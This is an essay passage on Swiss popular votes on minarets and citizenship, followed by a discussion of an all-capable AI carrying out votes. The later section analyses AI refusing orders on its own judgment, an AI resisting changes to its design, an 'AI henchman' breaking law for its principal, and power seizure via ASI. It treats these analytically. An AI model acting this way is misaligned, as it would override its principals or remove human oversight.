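In May 2007 politicians from the People's Party and a small Christian party launched an initiative to ban the building of minarets. Three municipalities had received applications to build one, and the whole country still had only four when it voted in 2009. According to Schwaller (2019), in *Überraschendes Ja zur Minarett-Initiative*, the government objected that a ban would violate equality before the law and freedom of religion, and might endanger religious peace by making Muslims feel discriminated against.

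The government also thought the initiative violated human rights that Switzerland had agreed to respect in international agreements, but declared it valid because the freedom to build a minaret is not among the few binding rules of international law that can void an initiative. Members of both chambers moved to invalidate it and lost. Parliament then advised voters to reject the ban, by 132 votes to 51 in the lower chamber and 36 to 3 in the upper.

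On 29 November 2009, 57.5 per cent of voters accepted it. Only Geneva, Vaud, Neuchâtel and Basel-City voted no.

The institute gfs.bern had forecast that 53 per cent would vote against the minaret ban, which left at most 47 per cent in favour even if all the undecided supported it. An outside study at Zurich University concluded that respondents had probably given the answers they thought respectable, according to Swissinfo's *SBC to use polls again after minaret debacle*. Opponents of the ban had hardly campaigned, perhaps because they expected to win.

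After the vote, Hirter and Vatter (2010) analysed a survey of 1,008 eligible voters in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Abstimmungen vom 29. November 2009*. Supporters of the minaret ban most often said they wanted to send a signal against the spread of Islam and its model of society. About one in six mentioned the treatment of Christian churches in Muslim countries, and only 15 per cent criticised Muslims living in Switzerland. Of all who voted, 64 per cent thought the Swiss and Islamic ways of life were compatible. Even among those who thought them very compatible, 49 per cent voted for the ban.

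Hirter and Vatter conclude that hostility to foreigners does not fully explain the result, and about 40 per cent of voters who wanted equal opportunities for foreigners voted yes. But people who hid their intentions from pollsters before the vote could also have given them a more respectable reason afterwards, so the share who simply disliked their Muslim neighbours was probably higher than 15 per cent.

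Soon after the vote, the Migration Policy Institute's *Swiss Vote to Ban Minarets, Sparking International Criticism* warned that the ban might not survive in court, but it is still in force. Appenzell's refusal to let women vote was overturned because the federal constitution ranks above a canton's. The minaret ban, however, is part of the federal constitution, so no Swiss court can strike it out. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights declared two complaints against the ban inadmissible because the complainants did not claim to be planning a minaret.

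Repealing the minaret ban would therefore take another popular vote, with a majority of both voters and cantons. The four cantons that opposed the ban have 3.5 cantonal votes between them (Basel-City has half a vote), and repeal would need 12 of the 23. Supporters of repeal would have to win over cantons worth at least 8.5 more votes, as well as most voters. The double majority usually protects minorities by making the constitution hard to change, but because the ban is already in the constitution, the rule now makes it harder for Muslims who want the ban repealed to remove it.

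The minaret ban singles out Islam in the Swiss constitution, and Muslims were far too few to vote it down. The ban affects few buildings and does not stop anyone from worshipping.

### Which foreigners got a passport

In Switzerland an immigrant becomes a citizen of a municipality first, and each municipality used to choose its own way of deciding. Some sent every voter a leaflet describing the applicants, then held a secret ballot on each one. Athens had also voted on individual foreigners by secret ballot, but mostly to reward them for services to the city. The Swiss applicants were ordinary residents who were required to have lived in the country for at least twelve years and had already passed federal and cantonal checks.

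Hainmueller and Hangartner (2013), in *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?*, collected the leaflets and results of 2,429 such ballots, held in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. Because they had the same descriptions that voters had read, they could compare applicants who looked alike on paper except for their country of origin. On average 37 per cent voted no. The following differences apply to otherwise similar applicants in the same municipality:

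| Applicant | Change in the share of no votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| From the former Yugoslavia, compared with northern or western Europe | +15 |
| From Turkey, compared with northern or western Europe | +13 |
| From southern Europe, compared with northern or western Europe | −1 (could be chance) |
| Had been unemployed | +6 |
| In a highly skilled job, compared with a low-skilled one | −3 |
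| Described as indistinguishable from a Swiss citizen | −3 |
| Born in Switzerland | −2 |

In Swiss votes on citizenship applications, applicants from Yugoslavia and Turkey were about 30 percentage points more likely to be rejected, when the average rejection rate was 24 per cent. Good German made almost no difference. Ten more years of residence reduced the share of no votes by about 1.7 points, so a Yugoslav applicant would have needed more than eighty extra years in the country to offset the effect of his origin on that share.

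Hainmueller and Hangartner found almost the same origin penalty in large and small municipalities. If the penalty came from things voters knew about applicants that were not in the leaflet, it should have been smaller in a town of 20,000 voters, where gossip should matter less than in a village. The penalty was also almost three times as large in the most xenophobic municipalities as in the least. It should not have depended on voters' attitudes if they had used origin only to guess how well an applicant had settled in. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute roughly 60 per cent of the penalty to dislike of particular groups and 40 per cent to guesses about integration, though splitting the penalty like this requires more assumptions than measuring it does.

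*Xenophobia and citizenship in Switzerland* (Washington Monthly, 2013) reports a 2008 poll in which 88 per cent of Swiss voters said that country of origin should not count against an applicant for citizenship. As with the minarets, people's answers to pollsters differed from their votes. A secret ballot would have helped the frightened opponents of the Sicilian expedition, but it also lets voters act on prejudices they would be ashamed to defend aloud.

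In July 2003 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that secret ballots on applicants for citizenship were unconstitutional. Rejected applicants had the right to appeal, so voters had to give reasons, which a secret ballot doesn't record. The judges also mentioned the danger that voters would reject people for their ethnic background. Many municipalities voted on applicants by show of hands at a citizens' meeting, and tried to keep doing so by treating the objections raised there as the reasons. In 2004 the court said it would tolerate this only for a time.

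### What changed when councils decided

About 600 municipalities then had to hand these decisions to their elected councils, mostly because of new cantonal laws. This let Hainmueller and Hangartner study the same places making the same kind of decision under two systems, which researchers can rarely do. Their paper, *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, uses data from about 1,400 municipalities between 1991 and 2009 and compares each municipality before and after the change, allowing for nationwide trends.

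Under popular votes, about 20 in every 1,000 eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Moving the decisions to councils raised that number by about 12, or roughly 60 per cent, with a margin of error from 44 to 79 per cent. Applicants from Yugoslavia and Turkey gained most, while those from southern Europe gained little or nothing.

A sudden improvement in the applicants cannot explain this, because applications took three to five years to reach a vote, too long for anyone to time one for a more lenient body. The municipalities that switched had not been growing more lenient in the five years before. The naturalization rate also did not change for immigrants married to Swiss citizens, whose applications a federal office decides.

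Council members are elected by the same voters, so it is not obvious why they should be more generous. The proposed explanation is that a council must give reasons for its decisions, and a court can overturn them. In interviews, 25 of the 37 municipal secretaries who discussed the causes said this duty played a major part. The increase was largest where the People's Party was strong and almost nil where it was weak, which would fit if the duty restrained people who would otherwise have discriminated. Councils naturalised more people in the year after applicants won appeals, but municipalities that decided by popular vote did not. The evidence about appeals is weaker than the rest because it covers only two cantons and includes few cases under popular voting.

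If this explanation is right, representation may matter less than having to give reasons. Municipalities that had voted by secret ballot and those that had voted by raised hand saw similar increases, so voting in public was not enough to prevent discrimination. A small group of ordinary citizens who had to write down their reasons might have done as well as a council, but nobody tested that.

Voters who refused immigrants citizenship for not fitting in made them less likely to integrate later. In *Catalyst or Crown* (2017), Hainmueller, Hangartner and Giuseppe Pietrantuono compared immigrants who had narrowly won their citizenship votes with others who had narrowly lost. Those who won were much better integrated in the long run, especially if they belonged to a marginalised group.

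### Whether parliaments treat minorities better

Defenders of direct democracy can point out that voters extend rights too. Swiss men gave women the vote without a revolution, and the electorate later adopted the equality rule that ended women's exclusion in Appenzell. In 2008, 64 per cent of voters rejected a People's Party proposal to let municipalities vote on citizenship applicants again and to abolish the right of appeal. This is a considerable point in the voters' favour, because they gave up a power of their own to protect people who could not vote. However, these later decisions did not help the people who had been denied rights in the meantime.

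Representatives have also abused minorities. Hainmueller and Hangartner quote John Matsusaka, who wrote in 2005 that legislatures passed almost all the laws that segregated black people in the American South, and that elected representatives interned Japanese Americans. France's parliament banned full-face veils in public in 2010, the year after the minaret vote. Matsusaka found no convincing evidence that direct democracy undermined minority rights more often than legislatures did.

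He was right that a list of bad popular votes proves little unless we know what a parliament would have done instead. We have a fair idea in the Swiss cases. Parliament had approved women's suffrage before the men rejected it in 1959, it opposed the minaret ban by large majorities, and elected councils naturalised many more people than voters had. But these are cases that critics of popular votes would choose, so they don't show that parliaments are kinder in general. The naturalisation study is much better evidence because the courts imposed the change on hundreds of municipalities at once. However, it concerns decisions about individuals, for which the law already set out what could be considered.

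The authors suspect that votes on whole groups would be even harsher, because people tend to judge a person they have read about more kindly than the group he belongs to. The minaret ban fits this idea, but the 2008 vote does not. The authors also warn against concluding that direct democracy generally harms minorities.

Another defence is that a decision lasts better if the people have made it. After 1971, few Swiss politicians had reason to reopen a question that two-thirds of the men had settled. But the changes imposed by judges also lasted. When women joined Innerrhoden's assembly in 1991, they and the men rejected a proposal to abolish the assembly. The cultural scientist Isabel Rohner writes that the meeting was unexpectedly peaceful, and that people in Appenzell still say they had thought women's suffrage was "only a matter of time". Voters also declined to overturn the citizenship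 rulings when they had the chance.

Prejudice can fade without court intervention. Hainmueller and Hangartner found that discrimination against southern Europeans declined over the decades, and Hainmueller told MIT News in *Why some immigrants get citizenship* that contact with immigrants can remove prejudice over time. The decline in their data could also have happened because southern Europeans had become a smaller share of immigrants by then. Meanwhile, discrimination against Yugoslavs and Turks grew as more of them arrived in the 1990s.

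This evidence supports the charge that exclusions persist under popular rule. Popular votes kept women from voting nationally for at least twelve years after parliament was ready to admit them, and the men of Innerrhoden kept them out of cantonal votes for almost two decades more. Voters eventually ended the national exclusion, but a court had to end the one in Innerrhoden and the ballots on citizenship applicants. It could do so because a higher law already protected the women and the applicants. Muslims who want to build a minaret in Switzerland have no such protection, so they must wait for voters to change their minds.

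## Carrying out the vote: human officials and an all-capable AI

Many people and institutions have stood between a popular vote and its effects, including ships' crews, generals, members of parliament, tax officials, and the courts and councils that took citizenship decisions away from Swiss voters. Some of them did good only because they were slow. An AI that immediately carried out every feasible order would replace nearly all of them.

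### From vote to effect

| Vote | Time until it took effect | Who could delay or refuse | News in the meantime | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mytilene, 427 BC | A voyage across the Aegean | The authorities, who called a second meeting; the crew; Paches | None from Mytilene, but many voters had regrets overnight | Yes, until the killing began |
| Scione, 423 BC | Two years, while the siege lasted | The generals; any later Assembly | Peace with Sparta | Yes, until the killing began |
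| Sicily, 415 BC | A few months until the fleet sailed | The generals, who had full powers | Egesta had only thirty talents; later, the siege was failing | Yes, until Syracuse blocked the harbour |
| Arginusae generals, 406 BC | Very little | The presiding officers; anyone who indicted the motion | None after the vote | No |
| Hyperides' decree, 338 BC | It seems never to have done so | Any citizen, by indictment | Philip offered mild terms | Yes |
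| Glarus merger, 2006 | Over four and a half years | Courts; 2,000 voters who wanted another assembly | Officials worked out the costs and details | Yes, fairly easily until 2011 |
| Immigration quotas, 2014 | They never applied to EU citizens | Parliament | The EU refused to renegotiate | Yes |
| Thirteenth pension payment, 2024 | Thirty-three months | Parliament, over the funding | Parties could not agree on who should pay | Yes, but pensioners will come to rely on it |
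| Marriage tax, 2016 (rejected) | None | The Federal Supreme Court | Officials had miscounted the couples | Yes, the court annulled the result |
| Women's suffrage, 1959 (rejected) | None | Nobody at federal level | Some cantons let women vote | Only for later votes |
| Minaret ban, 2009 | None | No Swiss court | Criticism from abroad | Only by another double majority |

When voters reject a proposal, officials have nothing to carry out. After Swiss men voted against women's suffrage in 1959, officials only had to continue as before. An all-capable AI carrying out votes would therefore speed up the changes a public accepted, but would not help people still waiting for the public to accept a change.

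When a vote had to be carried out, delay alone was not enough to prevent harm. The Athenians had two years to reconsider their decision about Scione and, as far as anyone knows, never did. Delay helped when somebody used it, as the Mytilenean envoys did, or when it brought new information. When the Swiss voted in 2014, they could only guess whether the EU would renegotiate, but within six months they knew it would not.

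The officials who carried out the Assembly's votes also did harm. The general Nicias stayed at Syracuse partly because he feared a trial in Athens. An AI that did not fear punishment would not have had that reason to keep the army there.

### The city's slaves

The Athenians already had workers whom they expected to obey and never to rule, the city-owned slaves whom the French historian Paulin Ismard describes in *Democracy's Slaves* (2017). Most officials served for a year and knew little about their duties when they started, but these slaves stayed on. They kept the archives, helped with the accounts, tested coins and policed meetings. Ismard puts their number at between one and two thousand, and argues that the Athenians gave skilled work to slaves on purpose, because an expert who could neither hold office nor speak in the Assembly could not turn his knowledge into power over the citizens.

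Under an Athenian law of 375/4 BC, a public slave sat in the market and tested silver coins. He handed back the good ones and cut through any that had a core of bronze or lead. If he neglected the work, he received fifty lashes. A trader who refused a coin the slave had approved lost the goods he had on sale that day. The slave could therefore overrule a citizen, but only by applying a rule that the citizens had made.

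A slave could also dislike an order without affecting the outcome. In Plato's *Phaedo*, the jailer, probably a public slave, tells Socrates that it is time to drink the poison. He calls Socrates the best man who has ever been in the prison, bursts into tears and leaves, but Socrates still drinks the poison that evening.

In the *Politics* (1.4), Aristotle considers what might replace such people. He calls a slave a living possession and a tool in charge of other tools. If every tool could do its own work, he writes, like the legendary statues of Daedalus or the self-moving tripods of Hephaestus, shuttles would weave by themselves and masters would need no slaves. He imagines that such a tool could either follow an order or anticipate what was needed. People who now argue about what a very capable AI should obey disagree over much the same choice.

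### What would become of the safeguards

With an all-capable AI, slow transport would no longer delay an order. If the Athenians could have sent theirs instantly, the men of Mytilene would have died on the day of the first vote, and Athens could not have sent a second ship to stop the killing.

Voters would have to contribute much less money and labour if an all-capable AI carried out their decisions. Athenians paid a special tax for the siege of Mytilene, and some of the men who voted for the Sicilian expedition had to row there. Voters whose AI supplies the ships and crews risk far less by voting for a war, so it would have been pointless for Nicias to warn the Athenians about the expense. To pay for a thirteenth monthly pension in Switzerland, however, the AI would still have to take the money from somebody, unless it could produce the extra wealth itself.

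Replacing officials with AI would also remove the reluctant ones. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, regard such officials as a significant safeguard against tyranny. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and civil servants, and some of them may refuse to help. If he can replace them with AI agents that pursue only what he wants, he no longer needs their consent.

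Reluctance did not always help in Athens. In 406, Socrates refused to put the motion against the generals to a vote, but the Assembly condemned them anyway. About two years later, according to Plato's *Apology*, the Thirty ordered him and four others to fetch Leon of Salamis. Socrates went home, and the other four brought Leon in to be killed. One refusal achieves little when someone else will do the job. The crew of the first ship to Mytilene did more good than Socrates did on either occasion, though they disobeyed no order and only sailed slowly.

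Waiting periods and second votes would survive only where rules required them. The Athenians got their second day on Mytilene through luck and good contacts, whereas Swiss deadlines are law. Even those deadlines would come under pressure, because an all-capable AI could draft a bill, estimate its cost and consult every interest group in an afternoon, and people would ask why they still had to wait four years for a vote. One reason to wait is that voters need time to argue about a proposal with each other, and a faster AI would not speed that up. Support for the food initiative of 2026 fell by about twenty points during a few weeks of campaigning.

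An all-capable AI could check facts and forecasts much better than human officials have. It would have weighed Egesta's silver, counted the married couples with children, and given the Swiss a range for the pension gap instead of a single figure. It might also have helped people argue. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model suggested less hostile wording to Americans who disagreed about gun control. Participants accepted its suggestions about two-thirds of the time, and rated the conversations more highly when they did.

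Better facts would not have changed every result, since the men who rejected women's suffrage in 1959 did not lack facts about women. Voters would also have to trust an adviser that could probably sway them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than championship debaters and professional canvassers did.

### Voting three times

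If an order takes effect at once, a public that wants time to reconsider has to build the delay into its rules, for example by requiring a proposal to pass several votes. The following numbers are invented to show how such a rule works.

Suppose that a rash proposal wins any one vote with probability 0.2 and a sound one with probability 0.9. If a proposal has to win three votes, and the votes are independent of one another, the chances are:

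- rash: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008
- sound: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If the votes were independent, the rule would nearly eliminate rash decisions and lose about a fifth of the sound ones that would have passed. But votes on the same question are not independent, because much the same people vote, they hear the same speakers, and if someone has deceived them they are probably still deceived. If a rash proposal that has won once wins each later vote with probability 0.7, it gets through with probability 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098, about twelve times as often as with independent votes. If a rash majority always repeated itself, the probability would be 0.2 however many votes the public held.

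To illustrate the rule's downside, suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are rash and 80 are sound, and that a majority for a sound proposal repeats itself with probability 0.95.

| Rule | Rash proposals that pass | Sound proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 4 | 72 |
| Three wins, independent votes | 0.2 | 58 |
| Three wins, majorities tend to repeat themselves | 2 | 65 |

With independent votes, the rule stops about 3.8 rash proposals and about 13.7 sound ones. When majorities tend to recur from one vote to the next, it stops two rash proposals and seven sound ones. Either way, the rule is worth having only if passing a rash proposal does at least three and a half times as much harm as stopping a sound one. A proposed massacre easily meets that condition, unlike most changes to the tax on married couples.

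The case for the rule gets stronger when promoters can keep trying, because one success would be enough if an AI carried out the vote instantly and irreversibly. Over ten attempts, a rash proposal has an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if it needs one win, but only about an 8 per cent chance if it needs three independent wins in a row.

The rule also does little unless the votes are held under different conditions. The second meeting on Sicily came only five days after the first, before anyone had discovered that Egesta had lied. Voters in Glarus had eighteen months to see how the merger was going. For second votes to work, the public would need to space them out, hold them by secret ballot, and have somebody look for errors in between.

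Requiring three votes a month apart does the most harm when a measure is urgent, because the votes take at least two months. After the defeat in Sicily, for example, the Athenians expected an enemy fleet at Piraeus any day. Urgent laws that expire after a year, as in Switzerland, suit rules about restaurants in an epidemic, but they would be useless for an execution, which cannot be reversed when the law expires. Whoever decides what counts as urgent also gains power, as the Swiss parliament did between the wars.

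A rule requiring three approvals a year apart would delay overdue measures, a harm that is harder to notice. Swiss women, who won the vote in 1971, would have had to wait until 1973 even if the men had voted yes every time. A public could reduce such delays by requiring three approvals only for irreversible acts and one for the rest.

It could also let a single vote stop an act that had taken three votes to start. That rule would have worked well in the case of Mytilene, but it would make long projects easy to end. A sound project that wins each vote with probability 0.9 has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten separate challenges, so opponents would have to clear some hurdle to call a vote, like the 2,000 signatures in Glarus.

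### Obeying the vote as worded

Even a carefully repeated vote does not settle how the servant should carry out the result. If it follows the text literally, the public keeps all its power and does not have to trust an interpreter. The Swiss People's Party wanted the text followed literally in 2016, when parliament left out the immigration quotas.

An AI that carried out the vote literally would have brought in the quotas, and the Swiss might then have lost the EU treaties that many supporters of the quotas had expected to keep.

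Votes can also be too incomplete to obey literally. The Swiss votes on the extra pension payment did not settle how to fund it. The AI could go back to the voters with several ways of paying, but if it picked one itself, it would be interpreting what they wanted.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky doesn't think it is enough for the servant to warn people before obeying. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines giving a man called Fred a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous but grants it if Fred tells it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. The Athenians had something like that genie in 415, when Nicias argued at length against going to Sicily but sailed after they insisted.

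A public has one advantage over Fred, because some of its members may listen to the warning and persuade the others, but only if there is time between the warning and the act. If a servant obeys at once, the public has no chance to reconsider and the warning is of little use.

### Obeying the vote within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their principals (the people they act for) only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. An agent without this limit, which they call an "AI henchman", treats the law as a list of penalties and breaks it whenever the expected gain to its principal outweighs the expected penalty.

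O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prison warden who punishes a prisoner for disrespect by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI runs the prison and does the same thing, he may have nobody to sue, because the AI is not legally a person, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. Since punishment after the event would not work, O'Keefe and colleagues want designers to build the restraint in beforehand.

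They prefer the law to moral values chosen by AI developers, who are a small and unrepresentative group. In a republic, elected representatives make the laws, people broadly agree on where to find them, and courts settle disputes about what they mean, whereas no equivalent body settles disputes about ethics.

This proposal is close to what the Athenians did after 403 BC, when they put law above decree. In 406 a law-following servant would have waited for a jury to rule on Euryptolemus's summons, whatever the crowd shouted. But it would have carried out the first decree on Mytilene, and it would enforce the Swiss ban on minarets.

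Some lawyers also worry that automatic obedience amounts to perfect enforcement, which people resent even for laws they support, such as traffic rules (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). Legislators may have written a rule expecting officials to apply it only occasionally. Designers would also have to decide whether the AI should follow a law's wording or its purpose, and the AI would then apply that choice everywhere.

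*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when an AI does them at its speed and scale, so existing laws may not cover them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI told to maximise profit legally would find loopholes that humans could not recognise. The threat of penalties would not stop it, and nobody yet knows how to make an AI treat the law as a duty, or how to tell whether it does.

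The most political objection is that an AI that can refuse orders takes some power from the public. If it decides for itself what the law means, it is in effect a judge whom voters cannot outvote. To limit this power, as the Athenian procedure suggests, the AI could suspend an order it thought unlawful and leave a human court to rule by a deadline. It would then have about as much power as an Athenian citizen who indicted a decree.

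### Obeying what people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky would go further and have the AI act on what people would want under better conditions. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision without getting him the diamond he wants. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for the diamond his volition. For humanity, he proposed that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. The AI should then act where those wishes agree.

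The proposal rejects simple majority voting. A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific result, and this difference would grow as its prediction of people's wishes became less certain. If those wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down.

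Yudkowsky demoted these rules to optional extras within the same essay because he worried that they would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first design with something better. He also wrote that he might scrap the whole idea the following year.

The proposal looks very good in the case of Mytilene. The Athenians regretted their decision by the next morning, and a system that could predict this regret would not have needed to wait for it. In Yudkowsky's words, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The system would also count the wishes of people without a vote, such as the Mytileneans or Swiss women in 1959.

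But a preference for stopping acts over starting them depends on what counts as an act. A cautious system might have demanded strong agreement before letting women vote, because that was a new measure. Keeping women from the polling station was also an act, which the state repeated at every vote, and the same system might have stopped it on quite weak agreement. Somebody has to choose between these descriptions, and the result may depend on that choice.

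The public also has no way to check the answer. Yudkowsky says that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition when Fred protests. He exempts the AI because it could predict people far better than politicians, and because he thinks a genie needs different precautions. Citizens who disagreed with the AI about their own deeper wishes would still have to take the accuracy of its predictions on trust. Better information also might not change what people want. The survey after the 2014 immigration vote suggested that it would have changed few minds.

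In Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution*, the philosopher John Tasioulas makes a different objection, aimed at a simpler scheme in which an AI gathers every citizen's preferences and picks the option with the most support. He argues that democracy depends on considered judgments about the common good, which citizens form by debating as equals and for which they then answer together. If a system instead predicted how the debate would end, citizens would have made no decision to answer for. He prefers AI that helps them deliberate, by supplying information or circulating alternative proposals before a vote.

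A servant that expected the public to regret a decision could explain why and call a second vote, without refusing the order. In 427 BC, this would have led to much the same debate between Cleon and Diodotus. The public could still make the mistake. Yudkowsky would count that against the idea, but Tasioulas presumably would not.

### Who would control the servant

All these arrangements assume that the public stays in charge. Michael Dickens doubts that it could under artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. His 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that liberal democracy depends on a balance of power in which no bad actor can do too much damage, and that ASI would end that balance even if it did exactly what its controllers wanted.

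His example is DARPA, the US military's research agency. Suppose it builds the first such system and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sent the army, the AI would defeat it, and if Congress ordered DARPA to hand the system over, DARPA could refuse. Democracy would survive only as long as whoever controlled the system allowed it.

The history of Athens supports this argument. Athenians twice recovered their democracy with the help of armed men who refused to serve the oligarchs. In 411 the crews of the fleet at Samos rejected the Four Hundred and elected their own generals. In 403 Thrasybulus and the exiles beat the Thirty in battle. Oligarchs with an all-capable AI would not have needed the crews and could have ignored the exiles.

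Dickens allows two possible exceptions. AI might improve slowly, with many people controlling it at each stage, so that no new system could overpower all the existing ones together. Or the AI itself might protect liberal democracy and refuse orders that violated people's liberties. It would have to resist any attempt to change that part of its design, so nobody could correct a mistake in it. The AI might also prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government.

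Several readers disagreed with Dickens in the comments. One thought that DARPA's staff would hand the system to the government, and that officials would step in before it became powerful enough to matter. The reader pointed out that Oppenheimer did not use the atomic bomb to take over. Dickens answered that DARPA stood for whoever built such a system first. The bomb is also a poor comparison, because its owners still needed thousands of people to build and deliver it, and could not use it to run a country.

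Another reader suggested that there might be many superintelligent systems, and someone else added that they could police one another. This is a better objection, because Dickens's argument needs one system to be stronger than everything that might oppose it. A third reader proposed having an obedient AI researcher design the AI that protects democracy, and someone replied that people would then have to be able to trust the researcher.

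Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Liberalism Forever* that writers on the far future underrate the institutions that helped liberal societies avoid similar disasters predicted in the past. According to the introduction to their Forethought interview, *Liberalism Forever*, they claim that most of the standard arguments for markets and democracy hold even with very powerful AI, and that several get stronger. These arguments give a society reasons to keep democracy, but they do not explain what would stop someone who controlled the AI from ending it. In past crises, governments still depended on the cooperation of the people they ruled.

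A public might also lose control without anyone seizing it. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, expect that people who find an AI very good at carrying out tasks will let it choose the tasks and then set priorities. They add that humans have a poor record of supervising automated systems and often fail to use the controls they have. Required second votes could stop giving the public control if voters came to approve whatever the AI recommended.

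In 411 BC, the Athenian Assembly met at Colonus and voted to give power to an oligarchy, the Four Hundred. An AI that carried out each vote as worded would have been taking orders from the Four Hundred by that evening. An AI that followed the law might have obeyed them too, because the Assembly had first lifted the penalties for unlawful proposals.
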